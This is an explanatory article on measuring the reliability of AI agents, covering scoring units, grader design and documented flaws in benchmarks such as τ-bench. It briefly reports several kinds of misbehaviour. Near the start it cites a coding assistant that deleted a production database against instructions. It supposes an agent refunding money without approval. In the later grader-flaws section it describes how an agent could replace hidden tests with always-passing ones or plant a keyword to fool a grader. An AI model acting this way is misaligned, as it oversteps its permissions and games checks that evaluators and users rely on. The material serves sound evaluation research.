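# Choosing the unit of analysis when scoring the reliability of AI agents

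## Actions, episodes, tasks and outcomes: four things a score can count

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. It reads a request, calls software, looks at the result and decides what to do next, without a person choosing each move. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, similarly describes agents as using tools, running in a loop and deciding for themselves how to complete a task. Companies let agents answer customers, write software and operate websites, so it matters how often they go wrong.

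NIST, the US standards agency, defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time interval. Researchers at Princeton quoted this definition in a March 2026 letter to NIST about testing AI agents. The definition is easy to apply to a pump, because anyone can see when a pump has stopped and a clock can measure the interval. For an agent, someone first has to decide what counts as one failure and what total to divide the failures by. The *unit of analysis* is whatever the score counts once, and the number of these units is the score's denominator.

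*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The deletion counts as one error among all the commands the assistant ran that day if we score each command, but as the loss of a database if we score outcomes.

### One refund request

A customer tells an online shop that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The shop's agent has *tools*, which are functions it can call to look up a customer, open an order, issue a refund or send a message. A written policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and get the customer's explicit approval before it moves any money. The agent does both, issues the refund and tells her it has done so. A *grader*, which may be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the agent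 passed.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, sketches graders that check different things in a very similar refund case. One checks that the support ticket is marked resolved and the refund processed. Another searches the tool calls for an identity check, a refund of at most 100 and a confirmation message. A third uses a language model to judge whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

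An *action* is one step the agent takes, such as a tool call, a click or a message. Judging whether an action was right is harder than checking whether the software accepted it. hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, a practitioner's guide, points out that a valid tool call can still be wrong if the user did not approve it or the system skipped a required check. The consequences of actions also vary enormously, from wasting a second by opening the same order twice to moving money with a refund. *EnvOS* (2026), a test of agents on clinic bookings and insurance claims, calls the consequential action the "commit".

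An *episode* is one complete attempt, here from the customer's first message until the conversation stops. Graders often judge it by its *end state*, the condition of the files, database or website when the episode ends. An agent can reach the right end state by a route nobody planned for, so *EnvOS* records behaviour such as going back to check a source but doesn't require it for success.

A *task* is one assignment with a fixed goal and starting state, such as a particular customer, kettle and order history. An agent can attempt the same task in many episodes, and the results can differ because language models choose their words partly at random.

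An *outcome* is what an episode causes in the world, including effects that appear after it ends. The refund in the shop's database is part of the end state. But suppose the agent never mentioned that refunds take ten days. After a week, the customer gives up waiting and disputes the original payment with her bank, which forces the shop to return it through a chargeback. The shop has now refunded the kettle twice. A grader that inspected the database on the day of the conversation would have found nothing wrong.

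The literature does not use these words consistently, and some of the differences can mislead readers. Anthropic's guide defines "outcome" as the final state of the environment when an attempt ends, which is what we called the end state above. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses "sample" for one attempt. *Tasks*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, uses "sample" for one item of the test set, "epochs" for repetitions of that item, and "task" for the recipe for a whole evaluation. A paper that reports 500 samples may therefore have run 500 assignments once each or ten assignments fifty times each.

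"Run" is used even less consistently. Rabanser and colleagues use it to mean one attempt. In LangChain's *Observability concepts*, which documents a product for logging agents, a run is a single unit of work such as one model call, while NAAIMES uses "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations. "Step" is usually a synonym for action, but *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) distinguishes the action level, which concerns what the agent will do next, from the step level, which concerns whether a particular step caused the result.

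### One log, five scores

The following log is invented because no real shop could replay the same customer five times and follow each replay for months afterwards. The agent attempts four tasks, with five episodes per task and ten actions per episode. That makes 20 episodes and 200 actions. A careful reviewer marks 14 of the actions as wrong.

| Task | Wrong actions (of 50) | Episodes passed (of 5) | Later chargebacks | Episodes that ended well (of 5) |
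|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Refund a cracked kettle | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B. Cancel a pending order | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| C. Return two items from one order | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| D. Split a refund between a gift card and a credit card | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 14 (of 200) | 13 (of 20) | 2 | 11 (of 20) |

An episode ends well here if it passed and no chargeback followed. Anyone who wants a single percentage can now choose among at least five:

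| What the score counts | Arithmetic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Actions judged correct (step accuracy) | 186 / 200 | 93% |
| Tasks that passed at least once | 3 / 4 | 75% |
| Episodes that passed | 13 / 20 | 65% |
| Episodes that ended well | 11 / 20 | 55% |
| Tasks that passed every time | 2 / 4 | 50% |

All five figures are correct, so a vendor could advertise 93% and a sceptical buyer could cite 50% without either misreading the log.

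Each of the seven failed episodes contains exactly one wrong action, which was enough to fail it. The other seven wrong actions occurred in episodes that passed, and they left no error in the end state. Some may have been harmless, like a repeated lookup. Others may have been a wrong entry that a later mistake happened to undo, or a refund issued before the customer had agreed to it. Step accuracy differs little between the two groups, at about 95% in episodes that passed and 90% in those that failed. Tasks A and D differ by six percentage points in step accuracy but by 100 in episodes passed.

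Each unit leaves out different information. Step accuracy counts a repeated lookup and a misdirected refund equally, so it doesn't show which errors mattered. A pass or fail for the whole episode doesn't show how the agent got there, including any rules it broke without leaving an error in the database. A task score doesn't show where in an episode the trouble arose, and with only five repeats it will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred attempts. An outcome score doesn't show how much the agent contributed, because a patient customer can still get the problem solved after a bad episode, and it also misses harm that hasn't appeared yet.

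People count different units partly because they use scores for different purposes. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research on agents, recommends step-level measures for debugging and for rules that must hold at every step, such as never leaking a password. It prefers episode-level measures for deciding whether to release an agent in a high-risk field, on the grounds that harm there typically results from a whole episode, such as a completed workflow or a clinical recommendation. It recommends reporting both.

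### Three choices inside one percentage

The unit is only one of the decisions behind a reliability score. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of research on agents' tools, explains that the guideline ICH E9(R1) requires a drug trial to define its *estimand*, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. This means specifying the population, the treatment, the outcome variable, how to handle events that interrupt the treatment, and the summary to compute. The review attributes much of the ambiguity in agent research to papers that leave one of these, or the unit, unstated. For a reliability score, it helps most to separate three decisions: what to count, how to combine the counts, and which wider population the score should describe.

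The available data sometimes determine what an evaluator can count. An evaluator who has only isolated tool calls cannot compute an episode pass rate. In a February 2026 study of agents in real use, Anthropic analysed traffic from its public API one tool call at a time because it could not reconstruct how the calls fit into longer sequences. It could link requests across sessions for Claude Code, its own coding agent.

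The rule for combining episodes is a separate choice from the unit. The log's 50% and 75% both use the task as their unit, but the first requires all five episodes of a task to pass and the second requires at least one. Researchers write the corresponding probabilities as pass^k (all *k* episodes pass) and pass@k (at least one does), and the plain average over single episodes, 65% here, as pass@1. That average can hide how failures are spread across tasks. If the four tasks had passed 3, 3, 3 and 4 times, the episode score would still be 65%, but no task would pass every time and every task would pass at least once. Rabanser and colleagues also criticize mean success rates because they cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. Outcomes can be combined by the same rules. No task in the log ended well in all five episodes,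 so a shop that required this would score the agent at zero.

Evaluators also need a rule for interrupted episodes. If a crash of the shop's server had caused one of task D's failures, an evaluator who dropped that episode would report 13 out of 19, or 68%.

The remaining choice is which tasks the score should describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the larger population of similar questions. The log's 65% describes performance on four tasks, but a manager deciding whether to let customers use the agent wants to know how it handles requests that aren't in the test. Milletarì and Kundu explain that repeated attempts can make the estimate of the benchmark average as precise as one likes, but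 uncertainty about unseen tasks remains, and repetition cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. If seven in ten of a shop's requests resembled task D and the rest were split equally among the other three tasks, the same agent would pass 26% of its episodes.

### How τ-bench works

Real benchmarks make these choices too. τ-bench (tau-bench) is a useful example because so much research on agent reliability uses it or its successors. The software company Sierra launched it in June 2024, and Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* calls it the de facto standard. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, which closely resembles the refund example. The benchmark covers two businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50.

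A language model plays the customer. It follows an instruction hidden from the agent and cannot see the agent's tool calls. In one retail task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more, but she wants to hear both amounts. The agent has a written policy and, in the retail tasks, 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. The software enforces some of the policy, for instance by rejecting a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules on its own, such as how many bags an airline passenger may check for free.

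When the simulated customer signals that the conversation is over, the grader makes two checks. It compares the final database with a target state that the benchmark's makers prepared, and it searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the episode's score is their product:

r = r_action × r_output

Mei Davis's episode passes only if the database shows the water bottle returned and refunded to the right credit card, with no other changes, and the agent's replies include both 54.04 and 41.64. The agent may look things up in any order and word its messages however it likes. This scoring method works only if each instruction allows just one correct outcome, so the team ran every retail task more than 40 times with an early model and checked those with low success rates for ambiguity.

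τ-bench counts episodes, judges them by end state plus a few required facts, and averages over tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with it to measure consistency over repeated episodes. The grader does not score individual actions, and there are no events after the conversation for it to score. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient" for real success, since an agent could issue the return without asking for confirmation, against the policy, and still match the target.

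In June 2025 Sierra followed with τ²-bench, in which the agent must guide a user who also helps solve the problem. τ³-bench, from March 2026, added voice calls and a banking business with 698 internal documents. It still scores the banking tasks by whether the agent updated the database correctly. The March release also repaired faulty tasks in the older sets. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a Princeton benchmark site, notes known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

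The choice of grader can change the result even when the tasks and the unit stay the same. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to judge τ²-bench episodes that the benchmark's own scoring had failed, and the model passed 92.3% of them.

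## Scoring each action

A careful reviewer accepted 186 of the refund agent's 200 actions, which gave it a step accuracy of 93%. In symbols,

step accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

where cᵢ is 1 if the grader accepts action *i* and 0 if not. Many papers call this the step success rate. The reviewer took N from the agent's own log. Most published tests of agents that operate websites and phones take it from a person instead: someone does the task once, and the score is the share of that person's steps that the agent would have reproduced.

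### Three ways to decide that an action is correct

Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset of people doing tasks on real websites, is the usual example of matching against a recorded path. Suppose a person completed a task in seven steps. At step four, the model receives the instruction, the person's first three actions and the page the person had reached, and it predicts the next action. That prediction is not executed, so at step five the model again receives the person's page, even if its own action would have led to a different one.

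*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), which introduced the web agent SeeAct, describes three scores. *Element accuracy* is the share of steps on which the model picks the same button or field as the person. *Operation F1* measures how much the words of the predicted operation, including any typed text, overlap with those of the recorded one. A step succeeds only if both the element and the operation are right.

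On phones, the model often predicts a point on the screen, so the grader needs a tolerance. *Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows a widely used script that accepts any point within 14% of the screen from the recorded one. *ElderBench* (2026), a phone test built around older users, allows 50 pixels. Across a screen 1,080 pixels wide, 14% is about 150 pixels, so *Bel* would accept some taps that *ElderBench* would reject.

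For agents that call software functions, the grader compares the function's name and arguments with an expected call. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is the best-known test of this kind. The grader has to compare meaning, because two differently written commands can do the same thing. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that comparing commands as plain strings wrongly flagged 15 of 35 pairs that had the same effect.

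The remaining option is to have a person or a model judge the action without a recorded answer to compare it with. Bel uses a judge to choose among an agent's candidate actions, and the main question in its prompt is "Is the agent's decision for this step correct or incorrect?" The same prompt has separate questions about whether the tap lands on the intended element, whether the action moves the task forward, whether it only repeats a failed attempt and whether the screen allows it. An action can pass some of these checks and fail others, so a single "correct" label merges several properties. A judge's scores can also be coarse. When Fan and colleagues asked one large model for a probability from 0 to 100 on each of 107,767 candidate actions, 56% of the actions received exactly 95.

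### Hard cases

The refund agent could find the kettle order by searching for its number or by opening the customer's profile. If the person in the recording searched, the profile click counts as an error. *GUI-Libra* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

share of valid actions = share that match the recording + share that are valid but unrecorded

The dataset can be used to estimate only the first term. The paper's bound on live success also depends on the second term and on how much the pages an agent reaches by itself differ from the recorded ones. *ElderBench* reduces the problem by merging several people's recordings of a task into one graph and accepting any route through it to the end, but a route that includes a step nobody recorded still fails.

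Omissions can instead inflate the score. Suppose the agent skips the identity check and performs the other nine steps properly. Its log contains nine correct actions, so a reviewer who looks only at each one would score it 100%. Matching against a recording works better here, because the person's identity check still counts in the denominator. A judge working from the log has to count the omission as an error in some later action. In one of Fan and colleagues' live episodes, the agent chose to tap Submit while a word it should have ticked was still unticked. The tap was accurate but came too early.

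When an agent notices a wrong click and undoes it, a live log gains two actions, one of them wrong, although the task may end perfectly. This cannot happen in a recorded test, because the model's predicted actions are never carried out. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *BacktrackAgent*, built a phone agent that checks the page after each action and replaces the action if the page seems wrong. On 2,689 tasks, it reached the goal page in 54.1%, but its actions matched the whole recorded path in only 33.5%. Its step accuracy was about 84%. So in roughly a fifth of the tasks, the agent reached the right page but strict matching counted the task as a failure.

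Step accuracy also counts every action equally, whatever its consequences. An agent that reads 99 files correctly and deletes the wrong one has a step accuracy of 99%. An evaluator can give the deletion a larger weight, but the score then depends heavily on the weight chosen. Live tests don't necessarily show how reliably an agent handles the actions with the most serious consequences either. In SeeAct's tests on real websites, human monitors sensibly stopped the agent from doing anything potentially harmful, such as placing an order, so the results provide little evidence about those actions.

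### A correct command that runs as something else

In all these cases, the agent's chosen action was the one that took place. This isn't guaranteed, because the agent's text passes through several layers of software before a program executes it, and any layer can change the command.

In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect with 56 small tasks, each requiring a single command in Bash, the common command language of Linux. One task is to create a file whose text contains a backslash, backticks, a dollar sign and both kinds of quotation mark. The grader checks the resulting file byte by byte, so any command that works will pass. The team then ran each stored command twice, once directly and once inside double quotes for a second shell to read, as can happen when a program forwards a command to another machine. In the second case, a double quote in the agent's command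 ends the quoted text early, and a dollar sign may trigger an unintended substitution.

The model, task, command and grader were identical in both runs, but the success rate fell by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points in all eight model configurations. Of 415 commands that worked when run directly, 292 failed in the wrapper. Properly escaping the special characters before wrapping restored every lost success.

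The models could also adapt if told about the wrapper. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 94.6% of the tasks when its commands ran directly, 30.4% when they went through the wrapper without warning, and 91.1% when one sentence in the prompt disclosed the wrapper. An evaluator who saw only the 94.6% and 91.1% figures would conclude that the wrapper hardly matters. Disclosure helped some models more than others, which changed the ranking. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed one more task than GPT-5.6 Sol when commands ran directly, but eighteen fewer when they went through the disclosed wrapper.

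Reading the command would not have exposed most of these failures. ShellCheck, a standard tool for finding mistakes in Bash, flagged only 34.6% of the commands that failed solely because of the wrapper. Exit codes are also unreliable, since between 23.4% and 47.0% of failed runs ended with a success code.

*QuoteBench* shows that the mechanism exists and how large its effect can be, but not how often it occurs in practice. To measure that, Yang and colleagues examined 47,828 commands from 261 real working sessions on Windows. Of the 11,982 commands with features that might cause trouble, such as embedded code or awkward punctuation, 10.0% had changed by the time they reached their destination. In Claude Code, one kind of change merged pairs of backslashes, and in 80.7% of those cases the wrong action ran with no error message. On Linux, by contrast, none of the 161,214 commands that outside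 developers contributed had changed, because the software there passed each command to the shell as a single argument.

These alterations also mislead judges. Yang and colleagues tested model judges on 102 failures whose causes human annotators had identified. In 56 of them, the cause was software that changed a valid command. A judge that read the whole log identified none of the 56. A version that went step by step identified 29, but it also wrongly attributed 20 of the other 46 failures to the software. Both used Qwen2.5-72B, which is now an old model. A stronger model might be more accurate, but it would still have to guess, because the log contains only the command the agent sent and the reply it got, not the command that arrived.

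### Recorded paths against live runs

A recorded-path score can be checked by running the same agent on the real website or phone. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites a 2024 web agent whose success rate rose from 12% to 36% when its makers tested it live. SeeAct's figures are similar, and they show how much of the gap comes from the strictness of the recorded test. The table lists them with results from *WebCanvas* (2024), which tested 40 Mind2Web tasks both ways, and *UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which tested phone agents on popular Chinese apps.

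| Tasks | Agent | Every recorded step right | At most one step wrong | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 web tasks | FLAN-T5-XL | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| 90 web tasks | GPT-4 | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 90 web tasks | SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| 40 web tasks | MindAct | 10.0% | 25.0% | 7.5% |
| 40 web tasks | GPT-3.5 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| 40 web tasks | GPT-4 | 5.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
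| Chinese phone apps | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.3% | not reported | 38.9% |
| Chinese phone apps | UItron-7B | 40.5% | not reported | 44.4% |
| Chinese phone apps | UItron-72B | 47.4% | not reported | 54.1% |

The live success rate is higher than the rate of perfect recorded matches in eight of the nine rows. The survey treats the recorded figure as a lower bound, which is reasonable as long as the website stays the same, because an agent that reproduces every click of a successful path should succeed. The exception is MindAct, whose live score is lower by one task in 40, and the web had changed for about a year since its training data was collected. When the recorded test allows one wrong step, its score exceeds the live one in three of the six web rows, so the direction of the gap depends on how strict the recorded test is.

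The ranking of agents can also change, which matters more to someone choosing one. FLAN-T5-XL and MindAct were both trained on Mind2Web's recordings. MindAct got 44.3% of the recorded steps right, compared with 28.4% for GPT-4 and 15.5% for GPT-3.5. On the live sites, MindAct reached only 25.5% of the checkpoints that human annotators had marked as necessary, while GPT-4 reached 41.1% and GPT-3.5 reached 35.4%. MindAct had apparently learned to imitate the recordings. The samples are small, though. GPT-4's lead over FLAN-T5-XL on the live sites was four tasks out of 90.

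Zeng and colleagues report that live results were consistently higher than recorded ones, which they attribute to the agent's freedom to go back and correct a mistake. That is plausible, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The recorded test had 109 tasks, and the live test kept only the 86 that could be completed in the live environment. GPT-4o graded the live runs, whereas the recorded test required an exact match. The live tests also used a version of UItron with further reinforcement training, so only UI-TARS-1.5-7B appears to be the same model in both tests.

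Newer results are also mixed. In *Why Generate a Click?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) added small components to a web agent that pick an action directly when they are confident and otherwise let the language model write it. For the smaller of two models, this raised recorded step success on unfamiliar Mind2Web sites from 40.9% to 44.0%, but lowered it by one to two points on all four test sets from GUIAct, another recorded collection. When run live, the agent's score rose from 12.5% to 13.8% on WebArena, a set of realistic websites, but fell from 53.3% to 52.5% on the simpler MiniWoB++. A different training method lowered the same model's step success on the unfamiliar Mind2Web sites by 4.9 points but left its MiniWoB++ result unchanged.

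An engineer could thus have predicted either a gain or a loss, depending on which recorded set they used. The WebArena difference is only about two tasks in 174, and the agents in that test had extra training on steps from the same sites, so its direction is weak evidence. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that differences of a few points in recorded step success are a poor guide to which version will finish more tasks.

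### What the scoring script leaves out

Even with the same recording and model, the percentage depends on choices built into the scoring script. Fan and colleagues document several in the script they followed. It skips every step where the right action has neither a target nor any text, such as stopping, waiting, going back or pressing a key. This removed 888 steps for one model. An agent that stops too early, or never stops, loses no points on those steps.

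The script also ignores the action's name. If the recorded action is a click and the model's answer contains a point close enough to it, the step counts as correct even if the answer's action is to hover there or to end the task as finished. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, often produced answers in which the script could find no action, yet the script scored 486 of 2,345 such answers as correct because the coordinates or text matched. When Fan and colleagues also required the right action name, Bel's measured improvement for that model rose from 12.1 to 15.9 points.

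Another rule in the official script drops a category of action from the score if the model gets none of its steps right. For example, if a test has 450 clicks and 50 scrolls, and a model gets 300 clicks right and every scroll wrong, it scores 60% with the scrolls counted and 67% with them dropped. If the model got one scroll right, all 50 would count again and its score would fall to about 60%. The rule made little difference to Fan and colleagues' results, changing step success on only one test set, and they kept every category in their main figures.

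Denominators differ between papers too. In Fan and colleagues' version, the three Mind2Web test sets contain 6,418 steps. On some of these the right element is not visible in the screenshot, and they count as failures. Gan and colleagues leave out 372 such steps in their main table and score the other 6,046. A model that got half of the visible steps right would score 50% by Gan and colleagues' method and 47% by Fan and colleagues'. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) excludes steps that require an action missing from the model's vocabulary. This avoids penalizing a model for actions it cannot express, but two models may then be scored on different steps of the same benchmark.

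### When action scores are worth having

Despite its defects, step accuracy is still used, partly because recorded tests are easier to run and maintain than live ones. A recorded test needs only stored screenshots and a script, and its questions stay the same from year to year. Live tests need working accounts, devices and a grader, and their tasks can break as websites change. *WebCanvas* revisited 780 Mind2Web tasks and found that 96 no longer worked on the current websites.

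Action scores also help engineers find where an agent fails. SeeAct first describes in words the element it should act on, then locates it on the page. On one set of 30 tasks, its step success was 39.1%. When a person located the elements instead, it rose to 61.9%, so much of the failure came from locating the right element rather than from deciding what to do next. A list of failed episodes would not have separated these two causes as clearly. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) criticises step matching for ignoring other valid paths, but it also objects to final success rates because they don't show how reliably the agent reached the result.

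Improvements found this way can carry over to real use. Fan and colleagues tuned Bel on recorded phone steps, then tested it live on two other models with the same settings. Task success rose significantly in all four combinations of model and benchmark. This is better evidence that recorded steps are useful for developing improvements than that recorded scores predict live performance, since the live models were not the ones in the main recorded comparison.

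The case for scoring each action is strongest when each step has one right answer, or when the evaluator has listed all of them. For example, a function may have to receive a particular order number. It also helps if the actions have similar consequences and the grader can see what the software executed. Comparing two versions of the same agent is safer than comparing agents with different training, because a habit of taking routes the evaluator didn't list will affect both versions' scores similarly. If the score is meant to predict how many customers will get their refunds, the evaluator should check it against at least some live episodes.

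Scoring each action produces many observations, which is an advantage but easy to overstate. Zeng and colleagues' 109 tasks yield 545 steps, five times as many data points. Steps from one task share an instruction, an app and often a misunderstanding, so they carry less information than 545 unrelated trials would. Fan and colleagues therefore compute their margins of error by resampling whole tasks, which keeps the steps of each task together. Separately, pooling all steps gives long tasks extra weight.

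## Scoring each episode as a pass or a fail

Judging an episode by its result avoids several problems with step accuracy. The agent can reach the result by any route, and it is not penalized for a wrong click that it later undoes. Styles, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe an agent working on *WorkBench*, a set of 690 office tasks. The agent tried to add an item to a board called "Front End", learned from the error message that the name was "Front end", and tried again. A grader that compared tool calls with a recording would have counted an extra, wrong call, but WorkBench compares its five databases with the expected result, so the episode passes.

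The drawback is that each grading mistake affects the score more. In the refund log, misgrading one episode would change the pass rate by five percentage points, whereas misgrading one action would change step accuracy by half a point.

### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | What it inspects | What it never looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the end state with a target | The files, database or website when the episode stops | The route the agent took |
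| Tests | How the agent's program behaves on chosen inputs | Its behaviour on all other inputs |
| Judgment of the final reply | The text of the agent's answer | Whether the database agrees with that text |
| Milestones | A list of intermediate results | Anything that is not on the list |

Comparing end states suits tasks that change records. τ-bench and WorkBench both compare the final database with one prepared answer. An episode therefore fails if the agent makes any stray change, but also if it reaches a valid result that differs from the prepared one. AppWorld, a set of 750 tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and Venmo, instead checks the final database against several handwritten conditions, as *ProST* (2025) explains. A condition can require that a friend received the right sum while allowing any wording in the payment note. However, somebody has to think of every condition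 that matters.

Code is usually graded by running tests, as in SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from real software projects. Tests don't show whether the code handles cases they leave out, or whether a project's maintainers would accept it. KernelBench, for example, tests programs for graphics chips on random numbers, but always with the same array shapes and memory layout. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) estimates that this inflated the share of programs graded correct by about 31 percentage points.

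When the task is a question, the grader may read only the final reply. An exact match fails "45 dollars" if the stored answer is "$45", while a search for the right string passes a reply that lists every possible answer. A language model handles differences in wording better, but its verdicts can be inconsistent. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the model that grades all 500 tasks of the MCP-Atlas benchmark. They gave it identical input twice, at the setting that minimizes randomness, and its verdict changed on 72 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks.

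### False passes and false fails

A *false pass* is an episode that the grader passes even though the agent did not do the task properly. A *false fail* is an episode that the grader fails even though the agent did the task properly.

A wrong answer key can fail a correct agent and pass an incorrect one. In one of τ-bench's original airline tasks, a customer complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The airline's policy allows a compensation certificate only after a change or cancellation, so the agent should check the facts and leave the database unchanged. But the answer key included a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed, and one that wrongly issued the certificate could pass. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues found this error when they reviewed the benchmark by hand (*SABER*, 2025).

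A false pass can also occur when the answer key is correct but the grader checks too little of the result. One task in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult computer work, involves processing a set of transactions. Its grader compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to. Zhang and colleagues point out that a result gets full marks even if it assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

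### How grader errors distort a success rate

Let *s* be the true success rate, *a* the share of failed episodes that the grader wrongly passes, and *b* the share of successful episodes that it wrongly fails. Then

measured rate = s × (1 − b) + (1 − s) × a

Suppose the grader wrongly passes 10% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of successes:

| True success rate | Measured rate | Share of recorded failures that are false fails |
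|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.0% | 1% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 78.0% | 18% |
| 95% | 90.8% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.2% | 85% |

This grader overstates the pass rates of weak agents and understates those of strong ones. The two errors cancel at a true pass rate of a / (a + b), which is 67% here. The grader also shrinks the gap between any two agents' pass rates by 15%, so a true difference of 30 points appears as 25.5.

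The bottom rows matter most for reliability. With a false-fail rate of 5%, an agent that fails once in a hundred episodes appears to fail about six times, so most of the failures an engineer reads will be grading errors. That rate may be tolerable when agents solve half the tasks, but it makes the benchmark almost useless for distinguishing an agent that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 99% of the time.

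Someone who has checked enough verdicts by hand to estimate *a* and *b* can reverse the formula:

s = (measured rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

The correction assumes that the error rates are the same for every agent, but they often differ because errors occur in particular tasks and penalise particular behaviour. A policy-following agent is marked as failing the $150 certificate task every time, while a careless agent may never be affected by the error. More repetitions make the measured rate more precise but no closer to the true rate.

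### The agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from a survey of 17 benchmarks, earlier bug reports and their own experience of building tests. It has three parts. *Task validity* requires that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the task should measure. *Outcome validity* requires that the grader's verdict matches whether the agent succeeded. The third part covers reporting, such as statistical significance and comparison with simple baselines. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten.

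An agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. It can pass because some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct final database is then the same as the initial one. An agent built on GPT-4o passes 35% of the airline tasks, fewer than the empty agent.

The 38% is better understood as a floor, like the 25% that guessing gets on a test with four choices. τ-bench doesn't necessarily overstate every airline score by 38 points, because an agent that looks up the ticket, explains the rule and declines has earned its pass. But an agent that crashes before its first action can pass the same tasks, so a score of 45% is less impressive than it looks.

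Other benchmarks had larger flaws. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace them without the password, using a test that always passes, and score 100%. CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, included an attack that makes a database pause. Its grader only searched the database log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated performance by 32.5%.

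Graders can also become too strict when the websites a test relies on change. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer software, and many of its browser tasks depend on live websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks, which lowered one leading agent's measured success rate on that part of the test by 28 percentage points.

These errors can change rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which rerunning SWE-bench Verified submissions with more thorough tests showed that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

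### Errors in τ-bench's answer key

Cuadron and colleagues found problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some answer keys included charges for free bags, the wrong passengers, or a flight cancellation the customer had not yet agreed to. Others accepted only one of several valid results. In one task the customer asked for a free checked bag, but the key contained a booking with no bags.

Cuadron and colleagues judged that the simulated customer's instructions also lacked detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. One, for example, told the customer to pay with "the credit card" when the account held two. Yao and colleagues had used repeated trial runs to look for ambiguous retail tasks, but they evidently missed many.

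Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answer keys, filled in the instructions and ran three models on both versions. The scores are averages over three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

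GPT-5 moved from last to first on the corrected version of the airline tasks. It gained 33.6 points while Qwen3 gained 9.2, which suggests that the grader errors did not affect all agents equally. However, the corrected version also gave clearer instructions, so part of the change may come from easier tasks.

Some of the 24 flawed tasks could still be passed. Several corrections only remove a needless lookup from the answer key or allow the same changes in another order, and a comparison of databases ignores such differences. On Princeton's leaderboard for *τ-bench (airline, original)*, one agent averages 58.8% on the 50 tasks, although passing all 26 sound tasks would give only 52%. Cuadron and colleagues put the practical ceiling at roughly 70% for the airline set and 92% for retail.

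Benchmark makers have since repaired much of this. Cuadron and colleagues released their version as τ-bench Verified. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the 26 sound tasks. Rabanser and colleagues compared that subset with all 50 tasks and found higher accuracy and better calibration, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. An agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency between runs didn't reliably improve, which is expected if a wrong key causes the same correct behaviour to fail every time. For the March 2026 release, Sierra adopted fixes from an Amazon audit and from Anthropic, among others.

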